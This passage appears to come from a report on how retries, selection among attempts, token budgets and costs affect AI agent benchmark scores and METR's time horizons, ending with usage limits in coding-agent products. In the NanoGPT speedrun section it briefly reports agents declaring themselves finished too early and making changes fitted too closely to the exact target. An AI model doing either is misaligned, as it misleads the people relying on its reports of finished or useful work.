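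Even the small gains on coding tasks may overstate the advantage of short runs. The two options had equal token limits but may not have used equal numbers of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, fewer than 8% of long runs used up their 30 million tokens, because most stopped early with a correct or repeated answer. Ten short runs could therefore use more tokens in total than the single long run. The comparison also uses the hidden grader twice, to find a correct submission within each run and to find a successful run among the ten.

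Splitting the budget helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. The FrontierMath results may be due to chance, since each of the twelve problems is worth 8 points. But the general pattern is plausible, because a model that can recover from its mistakes loses useful work when it has to start again.

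However, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in several fields and found that performance plateaued in longer runs, after which more computation often made the agents unstable and lowered their scores. Restarting after that point would at least avoid the decline.

### What has changed since 2024

Some of the largest gains from repeated attempts were reported in 2024, when single runs failed much more often. Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark, compared with 26.7% and $51 for a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

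These results again depend on hidden tests to pick the winning attempt. For 11.3% of the problems, the same code could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, which favors agents that make more attempts. Removing those problems left the results much the same.

On mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues also tested selection methods available to a user: choosing the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), or a combination of the two. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by 16 percentage points, but the largest improvement in any method's success rate was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting cannot select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

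*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) showed that retries could also make an agent's design look better than it was. Several complicated agents led the ranking on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 programming problems. For comparison, the researchers called GPT-4 up to five times, raising the temperature a little each time, until its code passed the problem's example tests. This did about as well as the best of the complicated agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much. They concluded that agent evaluations must control for cost, because developers can otherwise climb a ranking by paying for more attempts.

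A user could follow their retry rule, since the example tests are visible. But the rule suits short problems with good tests. They left open whether the more elaborate methods would help on harder programming tasks.

Since then, better models have come to achieve in a single run much of what used to take retries. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists four RE-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes or always failed. Opus 4.5 passed them in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6, released about three months later, passed them in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. If Opus 4.5's runs were independent, making six attempts at each task and always choosing the best would have given it an average pass rate of about 66%, compared with 97% for a single run of Opus 4.6. The list somewhat exaggerates the improvement because it leaves out the public tasks that Opus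 4.5 always passed.

### Choosing among coding attempts

Researchers have since concentrated on better selectors for code, which could help weaker models most. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Qwen3-32B made 16 attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Choosing an attempt at random solved 22.6% of the problems, and choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 51.4%. For a coding version of Qwen3, the figures were 39.6% and 65.6%.

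Stronger models leave less room for improvement from choosing among attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 on the same benchmark. The models solved 76.1% of tasks on average, and 84.4% of tasks were solved by at least one of them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the selected attempts solved 78.2%. This was about a quarter of the possible gain over the average, and only 1.4 points better than using Opus 4.5 alone.

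The gain is also small partly because a strong model's three attempts at a task often all succeed or all fail, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. *FunDM* (2026) excluded such cases by testing selectors on 100 tasks that each had both passing and failing runs, nearly always eight runs per task. Picking a run at random would solve 54.9 of the tasks on average. A model that read the task and the latest part of each run, and predicted whether the changes would pass the hidden tests, solved 74, which is about two fifths of the possible gain. The improvement would be smaller across a whole benchmark, because many tasks would have only passing or only failing runs.

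A trained selector can do considerably better. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to predict test reports without running the tests. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier selectors reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with the same attempts, and one of them improved little after about five attempts. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used publicly available selectors on 32 attempts and gained 4.5% with its largest model and up to 7.9% with smaller ones, well short of what perfect selection would achieve.

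Agreement between attempts is also informative for code, even though two correct programs are rarely identical. *CliffCompaction* (2026) trained a selector on features such as the number of steps in a run and the length of the solution. Its accuracy improved substantially when the features also included the number of lines a solution shared with the other attempts. The selector worked about as well on runs from a model it had not seen in training. But shared lines, like a majority vote, can mislead if most attempts contain the same mistake.

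Wrong solutions that look right are the main danger for all these methods. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more of them, and Iyengar later confirmed this on three coding benchmarks. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open whether tests written by a model would change the result.

At least one developer now publishes scores that include such a selection step. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super makes three to five parallel attempts at each task, then compares them in pairs in a tournament. With three attempts, this added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.9 on a multilingual version. These gains are modest for roughly three times the computation, plus the comparisons.

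Readers often can't tell whether a published score includes extra attempts. Of the 61 sources on benchmark results that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 28 did not state how many submissions a run allowed, and 34 did not state how many times the agent ran each task. Even a stated number of runs is ambiguous, because the developer may have averaged the scores or picked the best one.

### What these rules would do to METR's horizons

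An evaluator could apply some of these rules to METR's existing results. METR's published raw data include about six runs per task for recent models, enough to calculate a horizon for the best of two to six attempts. METR could also use its saved transcripts to have a model choose one of the six runs, and count only that run. Resubmission and split budgets would require new runs, because in METR's usual scaffolds a run ends with the first submission.

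The benchmark results give a rough idea of the size of each change. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission without feedback raised the success rate from about 53% to 66%, which increases the log odds by 0.53. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon would grow by 0.53/0.6 = 0.88 doublings, making it 1.8 times as long. This assumes that the odds improve equally on short and long tasks, and that METR's tasks respond as SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench do.

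| Rule | Evidence | Horizon multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Best of six runs, chosen by the hidden grader | GPT-5 on METR's suite, using Zhao's curves | 1.8 |
| Best of six runs, chosen by a model | The same, with a quarter to two fifths of the gain captured | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Resubmission without feedback | TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Resubmission with oracle feedback | TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro | 1.8 to 2.2 |
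| Ten short runs instead of one long run, chosen by the hidden grader | SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench | 1.2 to 1.4, on top of resubmission |

The range for resubmission without feedback is the most relevant to ordinary use, but the true value could be below its lower figure. That figure comes from an analysis of TerminalBench in which any correct submission counts, and it could fall if only the last one counted. METR's agents may also check their work more thoroughly before submitting, since they get only one chance. But prompting an agent to look again might fix some of the premature submissions that Kwa and colleagues saw in o1's runs.

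Estimates of the effect of several runs should use the actual results for each task, not a fitted curve alone. In one alternative model METR tried, all runs on a task have the same chance of success, which varies moderately from task to task. At the 50% horizon, this model implies an agent would solve about 95% of tasks at least once in six runs, compared with the 66% estimated for GPT-5. The model would greatly overstate the benefit of retries, but METR built it to test how sensitive single-run horizons are to the choice of curve.

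At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, multiplying a horizon by 1.2 to 2.2 is equivalent to about one to five months of progress. METR says its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a change of rule could easily go unnoticed in a single model's result. The rule would matter more if a developer compared its own best-of-k result with another model's single-run horizon.

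Retries also raise the horizon less than longer runs did on AISI's cyber tasks, for the same increase in tokens. Six full runs use up to six times as many tokens as one. If they multiply the horizon by 1.8, the elasticity is 0.33, and it falls to between 0.10 and 0.15 if a model selects among the runs. AISI found an elasticity of about 0.6 when it gave single runs larger budgets, although its agents could also correct wrong answers. On METR's suite, quadrupling one model's budget barely changed its horizon, so several attempts may be a better use of extra tokens there.

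## Cost records: whether longer horizons come from higher spending

A new model's longer time horizon may partly reflect more spending on each run. The limited cost records suggest that agents usually work for much less than a person would charge, but that each hour of work can become many times more expensive on tasks at the limit of a model's horizon.

### Ord's hourly costs

Over about seven years, leading models grew roughly 4,000 times larger, and the number of tokens they generated per task rose about 100,000-fold. In the December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the cost of a task had therefore risen faster than time horizons. Developers also made models far more efficient, so the growth in size and tokens isn't enough to answer the question.

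Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The hours count the time a person would need for the task. If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours and an attempt at a two-hour task costs $30, its hourly cost is $15, even if it finishes in 20 minutes.

If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If horizons triple while costs grow fivefold, the hourly cost rises by two thirds each year, and an agent that starts at a tenth of the human price costs as much as a human in about four and a half years.

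A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but every task adds a new cost for inference, which means running the trained model. If hourly costs keep rising, Ord expects practical use to fall further behind METR's trend, because the longest horizons would be too expensive when they first appeared. For example, if an agent first completes week-long tasks at four times the human price, and its price halves every six months, it takes a year to match the human price.

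METR told Ord that he couldn't answer his question from the total cost of an evaluation, because METR runs agents until their performance levels off, and sometimes long after that. Ord therefore used a chart from METR's GPT-5 report that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

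He moved this line until it just touched each model's curve. If h(C) is the horizon at a cost of C, the point of contact has the lowest value of C / h(C), and there

d ln h / d ln C = 1

Ord calls this the model's sweet spot. Just before it, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon, and after it the gain is smaller. He also marks a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to 0.1, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that the choice of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary.

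| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Cheapest | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |

For GPT-5, these figures imply about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task. The horizon became 2.7 times as long for about 25 times the money, an elasticity of 0.3. An attempt by o3 at a task as long as its horizon cost about $525. Half of these attempts fail, so by the cost-of-pass formula a success would cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for a person.

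Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable growth in inference spending.

### Problems with reading costs off the chart

The comparison between models depends heavily on OpenAI's prices. METR seems to have estimated them from the cost of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. He also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which would test the claim more directly. GPT-5 came out after o3 and had a longer horizon, but cost about a third as much per hour at the end of that horizon. Ord has since described his result as weak evidence of a noisy trend.

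In an appendix, Ord looked at METR's later chart for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which shows tokens instead of dollars. Longer horizons were again associated with higher token use, and the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and other models was smaller, although token counts aren't directly comparable between models.

The hourly cost at the end of a curve also depends on where the evaluator stops. Once the horizon has levelled off, doubling the budget doubles the hourly cost, although the agent is no worse. Ord's saturation points reduce this problem, but they are hard to locate when the agent submits only once its budget is nearly gone, which makes the curve jump at the end.

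The chart may also show spending limits rather than average spending. The token version shows limits, because METR counts unfinished runs as failures. Suppose 20 runs at a task produce ten successes, eight costing $2 each and two costing $40 each. The average success costs $9.60, but reaching a 50% success rate requires a limit of $40. If the dollar chart works the same way, Ord's hourly costs reflect limits like the $40 rather than averages like the $9.60.

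David Rein of METR gave a much lower estimate in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. METR was then limiting runs to about 8 million tokens, and he thought this kept the cost of an agent to at most a tenth of a qualified person's on the longer tasks. If the person is paid $120 an hour, an agent's run on a two-hour task would cost at most $24, compared with the $240 that Ord's figures imply for GPT-5. The doubtful OpenAI prices could explain some of the gap. Rein also didn't know the exact costs, partly because caching complicates them. He considered cost a minor concern at the time but expected very long tasks to become expensive.

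### Longer tasks or more spending per hour

An agent can cost more to run because it does longer tasks, which a person would also charge more to do, or because it spends more on tasks that take a person the same amount of work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a reply from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that only the second kind of increase should count as buying progress with inference. That kind raises the cost ratio, which is the agent's inference cost on a task divided by the cost of having a person do it.

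Ord's hourly cost equals the cost ratio multiplied by a person's hourly wage, so it already accounts for task length. Both sides therefore care about the same quantity but disagree about whether it has risen.

Redwood Research expects a model's horizon to grow roughly in proportion to spending at first, as a person's does, and then to level off. A better model gets more done for the same money, and its horizon grows proportionally for longer. If its cost doubles because it now completes tasks twice as long, the ratio of its cost to a person's hasn't changed, and developers may be able to repeat the gain. Raising that ratio has a limit, because an agent that costs 5% as much as a person can increase its spending on a task only 20-fold before it loses its price advantage.

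Suppose an old model has a one-hour horizon at a cost of $6, or 5% of the cost of a $120-an-hour engineer. Its successor has a four-hour horizon at $96, or 20%. The cost has grown 16-fold, but a factor of four reflects the longer task. To separate the effect of the better model from the effect of the higher cost ratio, we need to know the new model's horizon at 5%. If that is three hours, at a cost of $18, the better model has tripled the horizon, and the higher ratio has only extended it from three hours to four.

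Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came without a higher cost ratio. It mentions the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception, where developers learned to spend much more on inference relative to the cost of a person. But the curves in the post use invented data to illustrate the argument, so they aren't evidence of which kind of progress was more common.

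AISI's token counts support part of this argument. The fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task grew as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. At a fixed price per token, the cost ratio of the cheapest successes therefore stayed about the same or fell as tasks got longer.

AISI's experiment with larger budgets shows how spending can also raise the ratio. One model's horizon grew sixfold with 20 times the tokens, so its hourly cost at the budget limit rose by a factor of about 3.3. In general, if spending alone makes a horizon m times as long, and the elasticity is e, the hourly cost changes by a factor of

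m^(1/e − 1)

Doubling the horizon this way raises the hourly cost by about 60% at AISI's elasticity of 0.6, and fivefold at the elasticity of 0.3 from Ord's figures for GPT-5.

Even so, AISI's agents remained cheap to run. In its earlier study with Irregular, every run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60, or half an hour's pay for an engineer earning $120 an hour.

### What successful runs leave out

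In a second analysis, Redwood Research calculated cost ratios from METR's token counts and model prices. It used only successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon and found no rise in the ratio. This is more direct evidence against Ord's conclusion than the invented curves, but excluding failed runs can hide a rise in cost.

Users also pay for failures. Suppose an older model succeeds half the time and each run costs $5, so users spend an average of $10 per success. If a newer model also succeeds half the time, but its failures cost $20 because it keeps trying until the budget runs out, users spend $25 per success, even though a successful run still costs $5.

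However, counting the full cost of every failed run could overstate what users would pay, because a user might stop a hopeless run much earlier than METR does. A fair estimate would need a realistic rule for when users give up.

Successes near the horizon also come disproportionately from tasks that suit the agent. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, had mixed results on another third, and never solved the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, two thirds of its successful runs came from tasks it always solved. Those runs probably needed fewer tokens than its successes on harder tasks. The tasks it never solved aren't counted, because they produced no successful runs.

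The average cost of a success can also obscure the expensive runs that extend a horizon. In the earlier example of 20 runs, the two $40 successes raise the success rate from 40% to 50%. The cost at the limit could therefore rise from one model to the next, as Ord argues, while the average cost of a success stays flat. The average is more useful to a user who wants to know what a typical completed task costs, while the cost at the limit matters more to a forecaster who wants to know what it costs to reach METR's published horizon.

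The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain, because contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to repair METR's own code. At equal wages, an agent that costs 10% as much as a contractor would cost 50 to 180% as much as a maintainer. This uncertainty affects the level of the cost ratio more than its trend, as long as the human times for every task come from the same kind of people.

The ratio also leaves out the cost of checking the result. Kwa and colleagues planned a cost measure that would combine the price of the model, its success rate and the time people spend scoring its work.

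### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) has proposed a measure that gives people and agents the same budget. An agent's expenditure horizon is the spending level at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. With less money, the agent achieves more than the person, and with more money, it achieves less. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are their scores after spending x, the expenditure horizon is the largest x at which

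s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

The measure suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. Spending can include wages, tokens and the computing time for experiments. METR sees two weaknesses in the time horizon that the measure avoids. Pass-or-fail scoring discards information about how good a solution was, and the time-horizon method doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend. The missing budget rule matters little if the agent's performance levels off at a cost far below a person's wages, but it matters more if the agent is still improving when its cost approaches them.

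The two curves cross only if an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's. METR explains this with a model in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. If an agent makes more progress than a person for $1,000, running it again won't double the gain, because the agent already found many of the improvements within its reach the first time.

### Six models on the NanoGPT speedrun

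METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated what this progress costs when people make it. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records took about 140 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, then multiplied those estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' figures. It settled on 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

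The true cost per record is probably higher than METR's estimate. One contributor spent about 500 more hours over a year thinking about and discussing ideas, which he attributed to all 18 of his records. That adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported. The estimate also leaves out earlier research that inspired some of the records and the contributors' spending on GPUs, though the GPUs cost only about $300 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of work.

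METR then gave six AI models the program that set record 78 in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, run experiments on 32 GPUs and score its solutions as often as it liked. The scaffold prompted agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished too early. In most runs, about 70 to 90% of the cost went to experiments rather than tokens.

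Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes will sometimes appear to have found an improvement when it hasn't. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, with a speedup of about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, a person would achieve a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

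Not all of these gains would be useful in practice. The project's maintainer judged that acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. If the same shares applied at every level of spending, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to at most about $2,000 and GPT-5.5's to at most about $1,200. The maintainer especially liked GPT-5.5's more efficient way of loading data, which the model found by examining how long each training step took, but rejected changes that fitted the exact target too closely, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target.

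The assumed cost of human work matters even more:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work costs $1,000 per 1% instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks by a factor of about 27 and GPT-5.5 overtakes it. METR's description of the ranking as roughly preserved is true only at the two higher costs. The $14,400 figure exceeds METR's budget of $10,000 per run, so it seems to be based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would make no further progress past $10,000.

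Other features of the test could bias the results in either direction. Record 78 already included some changes made by AI, which left fewer easy improvements for the agents. But the developers may have trained their models on NanoGPT, which would make the agents look better than they would on a new problem. METR also used experiments inefficiently, but this probably matters less. METR expects that cheaper experiments would move the agents' curves to the left without changing the horizons much, because the curves are fairly flat where they cross the human line.

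The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the results may understate what newer models can do. METR also didn't test people working with agents, although many researchers work this way. A person could use an agent for the cheap early gains and then continue alone, or direct the agent throughout.

The curves are also relevant to the dispute about inference spending. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off at low cost, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. This fits Redwood Research's view that better models can use larger budgets productively. But beyond the expenditure horizon, a person would have achieved more with the same money, so a test with a large enough budget would count gains by the newer models that aren't worth their cost.

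### How the budget rule can reverse a ranking

In its July 2026 review of ability measures, METR compares several ways to turn such curves into a single number. An evaluator can score every agent at the same budget, as AISI does with its cap of 2.5 million tokens. It can score each agent where its curve levels off, as METR aims to do for time horizons. Or it can find the point where the agent and a person score the same for equal spending, which gives the expenditure horizon.

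Suppose a person gains one point for every $100 spent on an optimisation problem, and two agents have these scores:

| Spending | Agent A | Agent B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| $600 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| $900 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| $10,000 | 9 | 20 | 100 |

With a fixed budget of $100, Agent A scores 8 points and Agent B scores 3. If the evaluator keeps paying until both scores level off, at $10,000, Agent B wins by 20 to 9. When agents and people are compared at equal spending, Agent A ties with the person at $900 and Agent B ties at $600, so A ranks first again because its tie comes at a higher budget.

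A company that could hire the person would prefer Agent A. For $100, A does work that would cost $800 from the person, who can take over from there. Agent B needs $10,000 to reach 20 points, which the person could reach for $2,000. But an evaluator checking whether a model could do something dangerous should care about B's higher maximum, since an attacker may have plenty of money and no qualified people. METR's choice of generous budgets therefore makes sense for assessing risk, even though it can mislead someone deciding whether to buy an agent's work.

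Evaluators could also apply equal spending to time horizons by setting an agent's budget in proportion to the task's length. METR calls equal spending a natural choice for such comparisons, though the method doesn't require it. At $120 an hour, the agent could spend $2 on a one-minute task and $480 on a four-hour task. On tasks longer than half an hour, this rule would allow more spending than AISI's limit of 50 million tokens.

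The expenditure horizon has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget, because the curves never cross. In that case, METR suggests dividing the human cost of reaching a given score by the agent's cost of reaching it. This inverse of the cost ratio keeps rising as agents get cheaper.

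## Limits and retry features in coding-agent products

Coding-agent products limit how much an account can use over several hours, a week or a month, and usually let the user pay to continue. They rarely stop a task after a fixed number of tokens. They offer versions of most of the retries used in evaluations. But a product has no hidden grader, so the user has to judge whether the work is right or rely on visible tests or another AI model.

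### Limits on a single run

In METR's usual scaffolds, a run has a fixed token budget and ends when the agent submits. Work in a product has no fixed end, because the user can always reply with a correction. According to OpenAI's May 2026 guide *Prompting*, Codex works on each request until it completes the task or the user cancels. It may compact its context repeatedly, so the context window doesn't limit the length of a task.

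Users can set their own limits. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, from June 2026, describes a feature that keeps Codex working towards a stated outcome without a new prompt for every step. A goal can have a budget, and when Codex reaches that budget it should stop, summarise its progress and suggest what to do next. An evaluation would usually score such a run as a failure, but the user still gets the unfinished work.

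Claude Code has two ways to limit turns. Anthropic's *Getting started* (2025) lists a setting that caps the number of turns when a script runs Claude Code unattended. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* (September 2026) suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to a goal. This second limit is looser because Claude reports its own progress against the clause, and another model judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached the limit.

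A limit on turns is also a poor guide to token use, since an agent can run many commands in one turn. If the pipeline agent never compacts its context, 20 turns use 5.2 million tokens at 5 steps per turn and 20.4 million at 10 steps per turn.

The coding agent in GitHub Copilot runs on GitHub's servers and delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before adding it to the project. In July 2025, GitHub (2025) began charging one "premium request" for each agent session, however complex the task. This pricing favoured one long session over several short ones. A longer session cost extra only in server minutes, but asking the agent to correct a finished pull request started a new session and used another premium request.

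On June 1, 2026, GitHub replaced this system with charges for input, cached input and output tokens. GitHub (2026) called the old system unsustainable because a session of several hours could cost the user as much as a quick question. Copilot users therefore know which tokens count towards their allowance, but METR and AISI don't specify this for their budgets.

Codex can also run entirely on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that Codex creates an isolated environment, copies in a chosen version of the project and runs a setup script. The agent then edits the code and runs checks in a loop, by default without internet access. Of the products described here, this is the closest to an evaluation run, because each task starts from a known state.

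### Limits on an account

Anthropic and OpenAI limit usage over set periods. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a five-hour limit, a weekly limit, and a separate weekly limit for Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, all of which apply together. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* describes a five-hour and a weekly limit for some plans. The five-hour window starts with the user's first message after the previous window has ended. Someone who starts at 9:00 and uses up the five-hour allowance by 10:00 has to wait until 14:00, and can continue then only if some of the weekly allowance is left.

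| Product and plan | Limits | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Max, $100 a month | Five-hour and weekly limits, and a weekly limit for Fable | November 2026 |
| Claude Ultra | Weekly limits only, for verified accounts | November 2026 |
| Codex with ChatGPT Plus, $20 a month | About 15 to 160 messages to GPT-6.1 Sol, or 5 to 45 to GPT-6 Astra, per five hours; a weekly limit may also apply | December 2026 |
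| Codex with ChatGPT Pro, $100 to $500 a month | Weekly allowance, no five-hour limit | October to December 2026 |
| Copilot Pro, $10 a month | 1,500 credits a month, worth $15 | June 2026 |
| Cursor Ultra, $200 a month | $400 of AI use, plus a bonus | Undated |

OpenAI's ranges are wide because how much of the allowance a message uses depends on the task, the model and the settings. A user may send a message to request a small edit or to start hours of work. Neither company gives these allowances in tokens, so users can't convert them directly into an evaluator's token budget.

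Copilot's allowance is easier to convert to dollars because GitHub values a credit at one cent. SAMexpert's *GitHub Copilot licensing guide* lists the Pro plan's 1,500 credits as 1,000 that match the subscription price and 500 that GitHub can adjust as models and prices change. Unused credits expire at the end of each calendar month, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*.

Cursor, a code editor built around AI, also measures use in money. The figure for its Ultra plan comes from a reply in the thread *Clarification on ultra limit* on the company's forum. In an earlier thread from 2025, *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*, Cursor said it had replaced a fixed number of requests with limits on use over time. It expected that most users would never notice the limits, but warned that people who worked in several tabs at once or used background agents would probably reach them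 quickly.

These rules can change within weeks. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed a limit of 15 to 80 messages per five hours for Plus subscribers using GPT-5.5, then the newest model. Users noted in the forum thread *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?* that OpenAI had temporarily lifted the five-hour limit on July 12. OpenAI restored it for Plus on August 25, according to Morph's *Codex pricing*. Anthropic removed the five-hour limit from Ultra on November 1, according to ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained*. Data on how people used Codex or Claude Code in the summer of 2026 may therefore not describe how they used them in the autumn.

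### The price of eight million tokens

METR allowed Claude Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per run when it compared Claude Code with its own scaffold. To see what such a budget costs, take GPT-6.2 Sol, one of the models OpenAI released in November 2026. That month, OpenAI charged business customers 50 credits per million input tokens, 2.5 per million cached input tokens and 250 per million output tokens. Morph values a credit at 4 cents, which gives

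cost = ($2 × new input + $0.10 × cached input + $10 × output) / 1,000,000

If the budget counts everything the pipeline agent reads and writes, eight million tokens last for 124 steps. Over those steps, the model writes 62,000 tokens and reads about 7.87 million, of which only 125,000 are new and the rest are repeated text.

Without caching, the run costs $15.75 for input and $0.62 for output, or $16.37 in total. With perfect caching, the repeated text costs $0.77, the new input $0.25 and the output $0.62, which adds up to $1.64. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

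| Token budget | Steps | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (AISI's cap) | 68 | $5.17 | $0.71 |
| 8 million | 124 | $16.37 | $1.64 |
| 32 million (METR's budget for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 250 | $64.50 | $4.89 |

Caching makes the eight-million-token run ten times cheaper, and it saves even more on longer runs because they reread more text. Real costs fall between the two columns, since stored text can expire and compaction replaces part of it. With caching, the model's own writing makes up less than 1% of the tokens but 38% of the cost, so a model that writes long reasoning notes would cost far more within the same token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra, released alongside Sol, costs four times as much as Sol for every type of token, which brings the cached run to $6.58.

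Copilot charges for tokens at each model's published API price. If it offered GPT-6.2 Sol at the price used here, a Pro subscriber's $15 monthly allowance would cover nine cached runs of eight million tokens, but not quite one uncached run. At AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, the allowance would cover 21 cached runs.

OpenAI estimates that a typical Codex task with GPT-6.2 Sol uses between 2 and 15 credits, or 8 to 60 cents. With caching, 15 credits would pay for 59 steps of the pipeline agent, or about 1.9 million tokens. A typical task would fit within even AISI's cap, whereas the eight-million-token run needs 41 credits. These figures don't mean that users give the agent too few tokens, because many everyday requests are probably much shorter than the tasks near a model's time horizon.

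### What happens at the limit

A user who reaches a limit can often pay to continue. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes how subscribers can switch to standard API prices after using up their allowance. They can set a monthly spending limit or set none. According to GitHub, Copilot subscribers can also pay extra, and an organisation can set budgets that block further use.

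Codex users may be able to wait, buy credits or reset the allowance early. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* describes saved resets that OpenAI gives out in promotions, and others that selected subscribers can buy. Users can let Codex redeem a saved reset for them once 10% or less of the main allowance is left. If an evaluation let the agent extend its budget this way, the budget would no longer be fixed.

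OpenAI warns that a Codex task can use up a user's allowance or credits even if Codex makes a mistake or never finishes. An evaluator can discard a run that its own infrastructure ruined, but a user may have to pay for both the ruined run and its replacement.

Claude Code, Codex and Copilot all let users return to earlier work. Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists commands for continuing the latest Claude Code conversation or reopening an older one. Users can continue a Codex thread with another prompt. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* explains that Copilot sessions keep their history and work when the user switches devices or programs.

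An account limit therefore often delays a task without ending it. Suppose the user's allowance runs out after 60 steps, when the pipeline agent has found the fault but needs 40 more steps to repair and test the code. An evaluator with a 60-step limit would record a failure, but the user can resume five hours later and get a working pipeline. If the stored context has expired by then, the model has to reread about 62,000 tokens at full price, which costs 12 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol.

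Resuming a goal can also let it run past a limit the user chose. When Claude Code restores an unfinished goal, it resets the turn count, the timer and the record of tokens spent. A user who interrupts a 20-turn goal after 15 turns and later resumes it may therefore get more than the 5 remaining turns.

### Loops that run until a check passes

In the simplest kind of retry, the agent runs a test, sees it fail, changes the code and tries again within the same run. It can also correct a command that failed because of a typing error. METR's scaffolds allow both, so neither gives product users an extra attempt compared with METR's agents.

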